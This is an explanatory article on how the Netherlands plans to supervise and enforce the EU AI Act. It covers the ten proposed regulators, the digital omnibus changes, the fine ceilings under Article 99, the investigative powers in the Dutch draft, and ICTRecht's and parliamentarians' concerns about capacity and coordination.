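# Arnoud Engelfriet on AI Act supervision and enforcement in the Netherlands

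## Who is Arnoud Engelfriet, and what does the AI Act leave to each country?

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer who has worked on internet law since 1993. He is Chief Knowledge Officer of ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam, and wrote *The Annotated AI Act*, an article-by-article commentary on the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (AI-verordening in Dutch), applies directly in every member state, but each state has to decide which of its own regulators will check compliance. The Dutch cabinet published a draft law for that purpose in April 2026.

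Biographies of Engelfriet give different job titles because several are out of date. The bookseller Wristers still lists him as a partner at ICTRecht, and WordCamp Nederland's 2024 speaker page, *Arnoud Engelfriet*, lists him as general director and program director. His current title comes from ICTRecht's profile, *Arnoud Engelfriet*. He also leads the firm's Academy, for which he started a certified course for AI compliance officers, and lectures at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He joined ICTRecht in 2008 after nine or ten years (the two profiles differ) as a patent attorney and intellectual property counsel at Philips.

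He writes about legal software and has also built it. An older author page on The Next Web, *All Articles By Arnoud Engelfriet*, credits him with co-founding JuriBlox, a suite of legal tools, and building NDA Lynn, an AI that reads confidentiality agreements.

Most Dutch readers will know Engelfriet from his website, Ius Mentis. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, in *database systems*, describes it as a Dutch-language guide to intellectual property law in computing for lawyers and people with a technical background. Engelfriet has blogged about law and technology every working day since 2007. In *Open Minds, Open Source*, a 2023 keynote for the Dutch user group NLUUG, he approached AI through intellectual property, asking whether a bot may make art in a human artist's style and what happens when an AI system conceives an invention.

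The 2025/2026 edition of *The Annotated AI Act* runs to 450 pages in English, covers all 113 articles of the Act and has 168 literature references. According to Wristers, Engelfriet ties the Act's provisions to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common set of rules for product safety. That link matters for supervision because the Act's main enforcer, the market surveillance authority, comes from product law. This is a national regulator that checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply, and can act if they do not. The edition came out on 1 October 2025, seven weeks before the European Commission proposed to amend the Act and more than six months before the Dutch draft law, so it cannot contain his opinion of either.

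ICTRecht has published opinions on the Dutch plans, but not under Engelfriet's name. The firm's most detailed piece, *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities*, has no byline. Neither does its review of 2025, *Recap*, although the writer uses "I". The judgments in both belong to the firm; a view counts as Engelfriet's own only where he signed the text or a publication quotes him by name. The opinions on Dutch supervision therefore come from the firm's unsigned articles, and the details of the plans come from the cabinet's letter to parliament, the official text of the amendments and summaries by other law firms. Engelfriet may agree with his colleagues, and he has quite possibly put his own view in writing, since he blogs every working day and has annotated the whole Act, including its articles on national authorities and penalties. ICTRecht sells courses and compliance advice, so it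 has an interest in organisations following its advice to prepare early.

### What the Act regulates

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to each category. Article 5 bans some practices. The law firm De Clercq gives the examples of manipulative AI and social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. Under the transparency duties in Article 50, people must be able to recognise a chatbot or a deepfake as such.

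High-risk AI systems face the strictest requirements short of a ban. There are two categories of high-risk system. The first, based on the existing EU product laws listed in Annex I, covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device or a machine. The second, set out in Annex III, depends on what people use the system for and covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical Annex III system.

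General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are separate from these categories because developers can build almost anything on them. The makers of these models have their own obligations, including on safety and the copyrighted material in the training data.

Duties also depend on a party's role. A provider develops an AI system, or puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own responsibility. ICTRecht tells organisations to determine their role before the risk category, since the provider of a high-risk system has different obligations from the deployer. A company can be a deployer of one system and the provider of another.

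The AI Act does not replace data protection law. According to ICTRecht's factsheet *De AI Act*, the Act covers the safety and reliability of the system, while the General Data Protection Regulation (AVG in Dutch) governs whether the underlying processing of personal data is lawful. An employer can still break the law by putting personal data it had no right to use into hiring software that meets every requirement of the AI Act.

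### The calendar after the digital omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were originally to start in stages over the following three years, as ICTRecht's 2024 chart *AI Act Roadmap* shows. The EU has since changed that schedule with the digital omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded* (2026), and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June.

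| Original date | What was to start | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy duty | Adds a prohibition and softens the literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities and set penalties | Date had already passed |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for Annex III systems; Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Postpones the high-risk obligations; the Commission's powers start on this date |
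| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I | Postpones them |

The Commission's proposal had set the latest start date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. While the proposal was pending, ICTRecht told clients they might get one or two more years, which matches those dates. The firm also thought Parliament was far from certain to pass the proposal and advised clients to keep working towards the old dates.

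The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026) gives two reasons for allowing companies more time. The technical standards that providers of high-risk systems need to show that they comply came late, and so did the national arrangements for governance and for assessing conformity. This put a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected.

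The omnibus also changes what some of the rules require. Article 4 of the original Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about the AI they work with. Lawmakers concluded from companies' experience that this strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones most. Under the new wording, providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. This is still a duty, but a regulator would now look mainly at whether the employer took reasonable steps, and much less at how much the staff ended up knowing. The Commission and the member states must also help, for instance with training and information.

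The omnibus makes the law stricter in one respect. It adds to the banned practices AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate material without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers if they intend the system for such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A company that offers a general image generator is therefore not in breach merely because the technique could produce such pictures. It must, however, keep up with the state of the art in safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. For deployers, the ban covers only actual use of a system to make such material.

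Other amendments affect how many systems count as high-risk. The omnibus narrows the term "safety component", on which much of the Annex I route depends. A component now qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or limit risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. Classification therefore depends largely on how the provider describes its system, and providers and regulators could easily disagree about that description. The Commission may also limit overlapping requirements of the AI Act where existing product law already protects people equally well.

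Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy at the University of Brighton, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the package is the first major revision to how the Act is implemented. He links it to a wider political debate over innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

### Who enforces what

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office does this with support from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules started to apply, and they allow it to demand access to frontier models, the most capable ones. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement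 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

For all other categories, each member state must name one or more market surveillance authorities. The Dutch cabinet described the limits on this choice in a letter of 20 April 2026, published by the government's publication service, Officiële bekendmakingen. For AI in products that existing EU law already regulates, and for AI at financial institutions, the Act indicates which regulator is responsible. A government can depart from that if it gives reasons, but the cabinet saw no reason to do so. For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, the Act sets special requirements for the authority, above all on its independence.

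The AI Act still leaves considerable choice to each country. A government can choose freely or almost freely who supervises AI in schools, hiring and much of public services, and who acts against prohibited practices. It also decides whether to set up a new AI regulator or divide the work among existing ones, which investigative powers they get, how they coordinate and how much money they have. It sets the penalties within the Act's limits. The Dutch cabinet wants to use existing regulators and give the largest roles to the data protection authority (AP) and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI).

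All this should have been in place by 2 August 2025. The Netherlands missed that deadline, as the responsible minister had announced it would, according to Bird & Bird's *Netherlands*. The bill that names the regulators went out for consultation more than eight months after the deadline.

A single product can fall under several of these authorities. Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a Dutch employer uses the tool. The Commission supervises the maker of the model. The software company, as provider of a high-risk system, and the employer, as its deployer, both answer to a national market surveillance authority. The data protection authority oversees the use of the applicants' personal data, whatever the AI Act adds. In the preamble to the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU call on the Commission and the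 national authorities to prevent overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and diverging enforcement. How well that works will depend a good deal on how each country divides supervision among its own authorities.

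## Which Dutch regulators will supervise AI, and what does Engelfriet think of the division?

The plan that the Dutch cabinet published in April 2026 would divide AI supervision among ten existing authorities and give the AP the largest share. Engelfriet's view of this division is uncertain, because his firm's analysis is unsigned and his book predates the plan. The book's commentary on national authorities can reflect, at most, the regulators' 2024 advice.

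### From coordinator to regulator

The AP's work on algorithms began before the AI Act existed. Since January 2023 it has been the coordinating supervisor for algorithms where other regulators also have a role. This gave it no new enforcement powers. The cabinet wanted regulators to agree on how to interpret the existing rules before considering what instruments they needed, since new ones might require legislation. The AP could already impose fines under the GDPR when an algorithm processed personal data unlawfully. For example, it used the GDPR to act on the algorithm that DUO, the student finance agency, used to look for fraud.

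The coordinating task did not mean that the AP would become the Dutch AI regulator. In its 2022 advisory report on the new role, *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht*, the consultancy Privacy Company noted that the AP's budget for the task was separate from the AI authority that the Netherlands would later have to name.

The cabinet asked the AP's algorithm directorate and the RDI to advise on that decision and to consult all the other regulators involved. The RDI wanted sector regulators to come first, because they know their field well enough to weigh the risks, and it urged the government to name them quickly because deadlines were approaching. The result was Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), a letter of 7 November to a minister and two state secretaries. It proposed the AP, the financial markets authority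 AFM and the central bank DNB as new market surveillance authorities, working with the sector regulators.

This advice recommended the central roles for the two bodies that wrote it. That is no reason to dismiss it, because they had consulted the other bodies and knew the field, but they were not comparing the options as outsiders.

The cabinet says it adopted most of the advice. Security Management reports that Aleid Wolfsen, the AP's chair, said the cabinet had adopted almost all of it. ICTRecht sees more differences, mainly in the RDI's formal position, the exceptions for finance and the arrangement for the courts.

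### Who gets what

*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026) sets out the cabinet's two main aims. Organisations should deal with a regulator they already know if there is a suitable one, and a single authority should supervise the remaining areas to avoid further fragmentation. The cabinet chose the AP for these areas because it already works across sectors under the GDPR.

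| Field | Proposed regulator |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities by financial institutions |
| Transparency duties | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions |
| Biometrics, education, employment, access to essential benefits and services, emergency services and triage, law enforcement, migration, democratic processes | AP |
| Creditworthiness; premiums for health and life insurance | AFM and DNB for financial services; AP for other services |
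| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate ILT, depending on the domain |
| Administration of justice | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; chair of the Council of State's Administrative Jurisdiction Division |
| Toys, gas appliances, machines and protective equipment for consumers | Consumer product authority NVWA |
| Machines and protective equipment for professional use, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Labour Inspectorate (NLA) |
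| Pleasure craft and cableways | ILT |
| Radio equipment | RDI |
| Medical devices | Health inspectorate (IGJ) |

In the shorter version in ICTRecht's factsheet, sector regulators supervise the organisations they already regulate, and the AP steps in where there is no sector regulator. This could mislead readers about hiring software, which goes to the AP, while the Labour Inspectorate would get industrial machines and lifts. The cabinet explains that most Annex III areas match an existing regulator's field only in part or not at all. Dividing them up would mean extending several mandates and having each regulator build its own expertise in AI and market surveillance. The cabinet does expect the AP to make agreements with sector regulators, because judging a system requires knowledge of the setting where people use it.

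Within the AP, AI Act supervision would be independent of the GDPR work and have equal standing. One board member would represent it and would have to consent to decisions under the AI Act. This should keep the AI Act from becoming subordinate to privacy law. It also means that two parts of the AP could reach different conclusions about the same hiring tool.

The RDI would be the single point of contact that Article 70 of the Act requires, both for the Commission and for people in the Netherlands with questions. Together with the AP, it would coordinate the other regulators. According to ICTRecht, the text of the bill gives the contact and coordination tasks to the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, but the explanatory memorandum shows that the RDI will carry them out by delegation. Companies will hardly notice the difference, but it makes a minister formally responsible for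 coordinating regulators that include the AP, which must by law be independent in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

The courts have a separate arrangement because the AI Act forbids supervision that affects judicial independence. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise high-risk systems that the ordinary courts, the Supreme Court and two specialised appeal tribunals develop and use. The chair of the Council of State's Administrative Jurisdiction Division, the highest general administrative court, would do the same for that division. This keeps the executive from supervising the courts, but the chair would be supervising their own institution. The cabinet counts both officials among its ten authorities. ICTRecht places the arrangement outside the normal model of market surveillance and remarks that the total depends on how one counts.

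Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from a state-recognised outside body before they reach the market. Within Annex III this applies only to biometrics, for which RDI staff would recognise the bodies on behalf of the Minister of Economic Affairs. In all other Annex III areas, providers may assess their own systems. For software that ranks applicants or assesses students, a check by the AP could therefore be the first time anyone outside the company examines it against the AI Act.

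### One bank and three uses of AI

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, rank job applicants and answer customers in a chat window.

The AFM and DNB would supervise the bank's credit scoring. The cabinet names both in its letter but does not explain how they would split the work. If a company outside finance did the scoring, such as a telephone provider deciding whom to offer a subscription, the AP would be responsible. ICTRecht points out in its factsheet that fraud detection software falls outside this category, so the bank would have to classify it separately.

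The bank would answer to the AP for recruitment. The cabinet's diagram, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, lists exceptions for financial institutions that cover creditworthiness, insurance premiums, prohibited practices and transparency, but not recruitment. De Wijs (2026), in *Legislative proposal*, also reads Article 2.2 of the draft as giving recruitment to the AP.

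The bank could not easily avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its tool only prepares a human decision. ICTRecht explains that the exception for preparatory tasks does not cover profiling, which includes sorting application letters by the relevance of the CV. If the bank's HR department sets up ChatGPT with an extensive collection of prompts and data to screen CVs, the department may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's obligations.

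The AFM and DNB would check whether customers can tell that the bank's chatbot is a machine. If an online shop used the same chatbot, its regulator would be the AP. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*), so the bank has to comply whether or not the Dutch act is in force.

Prohibited practices complicate this further. If the chatbot manipulated customers in a way the Act bans, the AFM would act. The text of the cabinet's letter gives this task to the AFM alone, although the footnote to the diagram also mentions DNB. If the bank engaged in social scoring, the case would go to the AP, because the exception for finance covers only manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

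So this bank has three regulators under the AI Act, and one of them, the AP, also supervises it under the GDPR for the personal data in all three systems. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which the government lists as a fundamental rights authority, could also become involved if the hiring tool discriminates.

### One authority or ten?

Huub Janssen of the RDI contrasted the decentralised Dutch approach with Spain's single authority in *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel*, a speech he gave as chair of the European Working Group of Competent Authorities on AI.

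ICTRecht considers the Dutch choice logical but not simple. In its May 2026 analysis, the firm argues that AI is used across healthcare, finance, schools, infrastructure and courts, and that one regulator could hardly know all of those well. It thinks the AP comes close to being a general AI regulator without becoming "the AI authority". The drawback is that having more regulators increases the chance of overlap, disputes and different readings of the same rule, especially when an organisation uses one system in several contexts. The firm does not propose a single authority instead. It says the arrangement needs cooperation and data sharing to work, and warns that oversight can otherwise quickly become fragmented. It advises organisations to record the likely regulator for every AI system, along with the organisation's role and the risk category.

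This division could go wrong when one product falls under two regulators. Software that decides which emergency patients need help first may be both a medical device, supervised by the health inspectorate, and a triage system, supervised by the AP. The cabinet wants to avoid having several regulators for one product, but its table does not settle this case. A shop's chatbot that is not identified as AI and misleads buyers could concern both the AP and the consumer authority ACM. The ACM is not one of the ten regulators, but it can already intervene when companies use algorithms to deceive consumers.

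A single AI authority would not remove such overlaps, because the bank would still have the AFM, DNB and the AP for its other legal duties, plus an extra regulator. A single authority could, however, offer one interpretation of the AI Act. The Dutch plan has to achieve that through coordination, and most of the criticism in parliament is about this.

Five parties put written questions to the state secretary in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The conservative-liberal VVD complained that the cabinet had explained how it would divide supervision among regulators, but not why. That is a little harsh, since the cabinet does cite existing expertise and the cost of building new knowledge everywhere. But the cabinet did not compare its plan with a single AI authority in its letter, so the VVD had grounds for asking.

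The right-wing JA21 asked the most precise questions about overlapping powers: which regulator leads, how regulators settle disputes, and what the AP and RDI can do to enforce coordination. In its letter, the cabinet mentions a uniform interpretation, shared good practice and joint investigations, but gives no rule for deciding who is right when two regulators disagree. The social-liberal D66 suggested tools such as joint guidelines on interpretation and a common enforcement framework, which would help if all ten authorities followed them. The Christian democratic CDA wanted to know how citizens and companies would find the right regulator, and whether the AP could handle such a broad task alongside its existing work.

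The left-wing PRO worried that regulators might hesitate to act where their fields meet. It asked where the cabinet had departed from the 2024 advice and whether the regulators could accept the result. PRO also asked who may intervene when a technology company scrapes facial images from the internet without a specific target. Under the plan, this would fall to the AP because it is a prohibited practice. The party was also concerned about expertise at sector regulators for law enforcement and migration, but the cabinet wants to give both areas to the AP.

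Another objection concerns independence. In a case study that predates the cabinet's plan, the civil-society organisation ECNL (2024) called the Dutch situation a "scattered enforcement landscape". It described how the government withheld a report in which its own inspectorate found an algorithm discriminatory. The report became public only after the authority concerned had obtained a second opinion, from a commercial research group, that denied the discrimination. Spreading supervision over inspectorates could repeat this problem. The plan avoids part of it, because the AP would supervise areas where the state often uses AI on people, such as benefits, policing and migration.

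### Where the bill stands

The public consultation ran until 1 June 2026, according to Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026). At the same time, all the intended regulators had to test whether they could carry out and enforce the law, and the AP, the Council for the Judiciary and the advisory board on regulatory burden had to give their opinions. According to Out-Law News' *AI compliance to be overseen by 10 Dutch regulators*, officials may revise the draft after that, so the division of April 2026 is not final.

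The revised bill then goes to the council of ministers and to the Council of State for advice. The cabinet can submit the bill to the House of Representatives only after finding all the money for it, and the Senate votes last. It is unclear how far the bill has come since the consultation, or what the state secretary's answer to the five parties was. The cabinet accepted the delay so that it could design the supervision carefully. The ten authorities formally receive their tasks and powers under the AI Act only when the Dutch act enters into force.

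## What fines and checks can organisations expect, and are the regulators ready?

A company that uses AI in a banned way risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, though no Dutch regulator can impose it before the implementation act is in force.

Engelfriet's book includes commentary on Article 99, which covers penalties, but he is not known to have discussed Dutch fines or the regulators' priorities or readiness in a signed text, or to have compared them there with how the AP has enforced the GDPR. His firm, ICTRecht, believes the Dutch draft gives the AI Act "real teeth", but asks whether the cabinet will adjust the budget to match.

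### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, depending on the breach. Each has a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to most companies, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), according to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*.

| Breach | Ceiling | Large company, turnover €1 billion | Small company, turnover €20 million |
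|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €1.4 million |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €200,000 |

For a prohibited practice, the large company's maximum fine is €70 million, because 7% of its €1 billion turnover is more than €35 million. The small company's maximum is €1.4 million, which is 7% of its turnover, because the lower of the two amounts applies to it.

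Companies just too big to be SMEs are worst off. Under the EU definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For a prohibited practice, an SME with a turnover of €50 million would pay at most €3.5 million, while a company with the same turnover but 300 staff could pay €35 million, or 70% of its annual turnover.

In its digital omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission sought to soften this by extending the lower-amount rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition but are still fairly small. It left the three ceilings unchanged. Small mid-caps should check the adopted wording before counting on the lower figure. The omnibus also makes the highest ceiling apply to more cases, because it adds AI that makes intimate images without consent to the prohibited practices.

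DATUREX considers the deterrent effect equal to that of the GDPR, which is roughly right. The GDPR's highest ceiling is €20 million or 4% of turnover. For the company with €1 billion in turnover, the maximum is €40 million under the GDPR, against €70 million for a prohibited practice and €30 million for most other breaches of the AI Act. An employer with an unlawful hiring tool could break both laws. Article 99 requires regulators to consider fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, but it does not rule out a second fine.

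These figures are maximums and are a poor guide to what a typical offender would pay. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and must take the interests of SMEs into account. The same paragraph lets countries include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

### What the Dutch draft adds

The Dutch bill, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, refers to the maximum fines in Article 99 of the AI Act and to the rule for smaller firms, rather than setting its own amounts. A change to that article should therefore apply in the Netherlands without a new Dutch act.

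The draft adds to the duties that regulators can enforce with a fine. Article 99 lists the main obligations of providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The Dutch list also includes reporting serious incidents, registering certain systems, and explaining an AI-assisted decision to the person it affects. Breaching any of these duties could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

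The article on fines leaves out the AI literacy duty, which the AP, AFM and DNB would supervise. They could order an employer to take measures, but could not fine it simply for neglecting the duty. The omnibus has also softened the duty, so the risk for an employer with an incomplete training programme looks small.

The AI Act lets each country decide how far regulators may fine public bodies. The Dutch article on fines makes no exception for them, so a municipality that used a prohibited system would apparently be as liable as a company. Because a municipality has no commercial turnover, its maximum fine would be the fixed amount of €35 million.

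None of the draft's enforcement chapter applies to the two officials who would supervise the courts' AI, so they could not fine a court, give it a binding order under that chapter or investigate it under a false identity. This protects judicial independence, but leaves the officials with little more than persuasion if a court disagrees with them.

The same chapter does not cover the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The inspectorates for those products would need to get their powers from other legislation, presumably the product laws they already enforce. If an organisation has both kinds of high-risk AI, the rules below may not apply to all of it.

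### Investigations and orders

ICTRecht finds the power to investigate under a false identity the most striking part of the draft. An inspector may give false or incomplete personal details to obtain or access an AI system, if the task requires it. The firm compares this to mystery shopping and considers it relevant for systems that are hard to check from the outside. For example, an inspector could open an account with a chatbot under an invented name and see whether it identifies itself as a machine.

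The draft requires the inspector to write a report afterwards stating why the false identity was necessary, which false details they gave, how and when they investigated, and what they found. This gives a company a written account to contest later, for instance if it thinks the regulator could have asked for access.

Other investigative powers come from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Inspectors can demand documents, visit without notice and enter business premises. The Dutch draft would also allow them to enter a home without the resident's consent, for example if a developer runs a company there. They would first need permission from an examining magistrate, and their request would have to explain why the entry is proportionate and why less intrusive means would not work.

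If a system breaks the rules, the regulator can require the company to correct it, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also act when a provider has wrongly classified an Annex III system as not high-risk. This matters for the many companies that hope to use the exception for preparatory tasks, because providers decide for themselves whether it applies. The regulator can also issue an order for a system that meets all the requirements if it still poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

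Regulators could enforce such duties with a *last onder bestuursdwang*, an order to put something right within a set period. If the offender doesn't comply, the authority may do it at the offender's expense. Under general Dutch administrative law, an authority with this power can instead impose a penalty payment, which the company owes for as long as it fails to comply. This is often more practical for software, since a regulator would struggle to repair another organisation's hiring tool.

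The authority has a separate power to deal with serious risks online. Suppose a company offers an app that undresses people in photographs and ignores the regulator. If nothing else works, the authority may order anyone able to do so, such as a hosting company, to remove content, restrict access or show users a warning. This also requires the magistrate's permission. The order must not result in internet traffic being blocked or filtered, so an app on a foreign server could remain available if the host refuses to cooperate.

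The draft allows regulators to charge the company for the costs of using their powers, in addition to any fine, at rates that the minister will set. Providers may supply the required documentation in English or Dutch, which is a small advantage for them.

### What the regulators will look at first

Before the Dutch draft existed, *The Netherlands to take sector-by-sector approach to EU AI Act enforcement* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sven Stevenson of the AP expected enforcement to focus first on prohibited practices and gradually move to high-risk systems. He also wanted regulators to study how AI is actually used and to keep updating their guidance. Organisations can therefore expect the AP's interpretation to change as it sees more cases. This is sensible for a new law, but it makes compliance harder for companies that relied on an early version.

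The omnibus has since made this order almost unavoidable. The bans and transparency duties already apply, but most high-risk obligations have been postponed, so a regulator has few high-risk requirements to check for now. A company with a borderline Article 5 practice has more reason to worry than one with an unfinished risk management file for a recruitment system. According to ICTRecht's factsheet, a system that carries out a prohibited practice has to stop immediately, even if it has been in use for years. Under a transitional arrangement, older high-risk systems come under the requirements only after a substantial change. The firm suggests thinking of a change that the market would see as version 2.0 or 3.0, but this is a rule of thumb that isn't in the Act.

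Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, reported in August that, according to the AP, certain organisations should already be preparing for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which becomes compulsory in December 2027. Before these deployers start using a high-risk system, they will have to work out how it could harm people's rights and what they will do about that.

According to ICTRecht, the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies roughly to deployers in the public sector and to a few specific tasks in the private sector. An ordinary company that wants to assess its staff with AI needs the GDPR's data protection impact assessment but no FRIA. The FRIA also covers risks beyond personal data, including those to society, and puts more emphasis on human oversight and complaint handling. An organisation that needs both may combine them in one document,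 and the Dutch government offers free templates. The draft lists the FRIA among the duties that can lead to a fine, so a municipality that skipped it could be fined even if its system worked properly.

Cross-border cases will probably be harder. Stevenson called them a challenge, and the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, has no lead authority to handle a company's cross-border cases. A provider in another member state could therefore face several national regulators that disagree about the same system.

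### Enforcement before the Dutch act is in force

Companies must still meet their obligations despite the missed deadline of 2 August 2025, because the regulation applies directly. The delay does affect the regulators, because the Act leaves enforcement powers and procedures partly to national law, as Pinsent Masons (2026) noted when the draft came out.

In the meantime, enforcement against AI runs largely through the GDPR, for which the AP needs no new powers, according to Law & More's *AI in your Dutch business*. The GDPR covers hiring software, social scoring and facial recognition because they all process personal data. But the AP has to prove a breach of the GDPR itself, and showing that Article 5 of the AI Act forbids the practice is not enough. The GDPR is also less useful when a chatbot's users aren't told that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a banned practice may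 be able to rely on the AI Act in a civil court, but they would have to bring and pay for the case themselves.

It is unclear whether the AP could later fine a company for what it did during this period. Dutch administrative law allows a sanction only if a legal rule already described both the offence and the sanction when the conduct took place. A company would argue that the Dutch power to fine did not exist yet. The AP could answer that Article 99 has set out the offences and maximum amounts since August 2025. The company seems to have the better argument for conduct that ended before the Dutch act takes effect. If the practice continues after that date, this objection largely no longer applies, so companies would be unwise to treat the delay as an amnesty.

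Members of the Tweede Kamer have asked the state secretary about this gap. JA21 wanted a list of what regulators can and cannot do in the interim, and the CDA asked how the cabinet would give companies and citizens legal certainty. The VVD asked whether the Commission might start an infringement procedure against the Netherlands. PRO complained that the cabinet habitually implements digital legislation late and pointed out that practices the Act bans are still common.

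The cabinet accepted the delay to allow for careful design. Part of the extra time went into the regulators' feasibility checks and the public consultation. According to a note from the ministry's Directie Digitale Economie, the consultation was not compulsory for a bill that implements EU law, but officials considered it desirable because of the public interest in AI.

These are decent reasons for taking a few months longer, but they do not explain the whole delay. The AP and RDI delivered their final advice in November 2024, nine months before the deadline, and the draft followed more than seventeen months later. A change of government in between may have slowed things down. The postponement of the high-risk rules has made the delay less harmful, since the regulators' largest task has moved back too. But the gap remains for prohibited practices, where the AP had said it would begin.

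### Money, staff and the AP's own doubts

Before the AI Act took effect, a board member of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) told lawmakers that the authority worried it was not ready to enforce the Act, according to MLex's *Dutch capacity to enforce EU's AI Act is in doubt*. In their 2024 advice, the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur made sufficient money and capacity a condition for taking on the new tasks. Outsiders have also looked at the AP, which is useful because a regulator asking for a larger budget has an interest in describing its current one as inadequate.

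Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot evaluated how the AP functions as a whole. Their *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025) describes considerable tension between what the AP wants, what others expect of it and what it can do. The AP did not yet have the operational capacity to deliver what its mission promises. The evaluators also found that the AP could count complaints, fines and completed investigations but could not measure their effect on the protection of citizens. It therefore could not choose interventions based on how well they protect people.

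The evaluation mostly concerns data protection, and the AP would run its AI supervision separately, under a separate board member. The second finding still seems important for the AI Act. The AP would have to choose between cases in schools, recruitment, benefits, policing and migration, and without a measure of results it might easily favour the cases that produce a visible fine.

The best-known budget figure is for the AP's coordinating work on algorithms, for which the cabinet allocated €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million in 2026. The authority therefore did not have to start from nothing, but the figure is a poor guide to what the AI Act will require because the money was for spotting risks and bringing regulators together. Investigating companies, testing their systems and defending fines in court will probably cost more.

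By its half-yearly report in March 2026, the AP was more concerned about speed and urged the newly formed government to hurry up with implementation, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*. The AP's AI Impact Barometer had turned red, ICTRecht reports. The authority warned of unsafe and discriminatory algorithms while effective enforcement was not always possible. After the draft appeared, the AP called the new work a significant expansion of its tasks and said supervisory capacity would grow further in the coming period, according to Security Management.

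How much it will grow depends on the costs, which the cabinet was still calculating when it presented its plan. The cabinet also left open whether regulators would get extra money or have to shift priorities within their existing budgets. In their questions, members of the Tweede Kamer were sceptical about the second option. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect the new supervision without considerable extra cost, and noted that the AP had repeatedly said it lacked the means for its current tasks. D66 asked whether the regulators had enough technical expertise, and JA21 added that AI specialists are scarce.

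This affects the smaller regulators as well as the AP. An inspectorate that sees an AI product a few times a year still needs someone who can judge its training data and test results. The cabinet wants regulators to share knowledge, and pooling these specialists would help, but each can work on only one case at a time.

The regulators must jointly set up a sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies can develop and test AI under supervision. The draft lets each authority cap the capacity it provides for the sandbox and requires it to refuse applications above the cap. It has no similar provision for enforcement. PRO expects that the AP will have to prioritise some tasks over others if the money falls short, and it asked the cabinet to promise that this would not happen.
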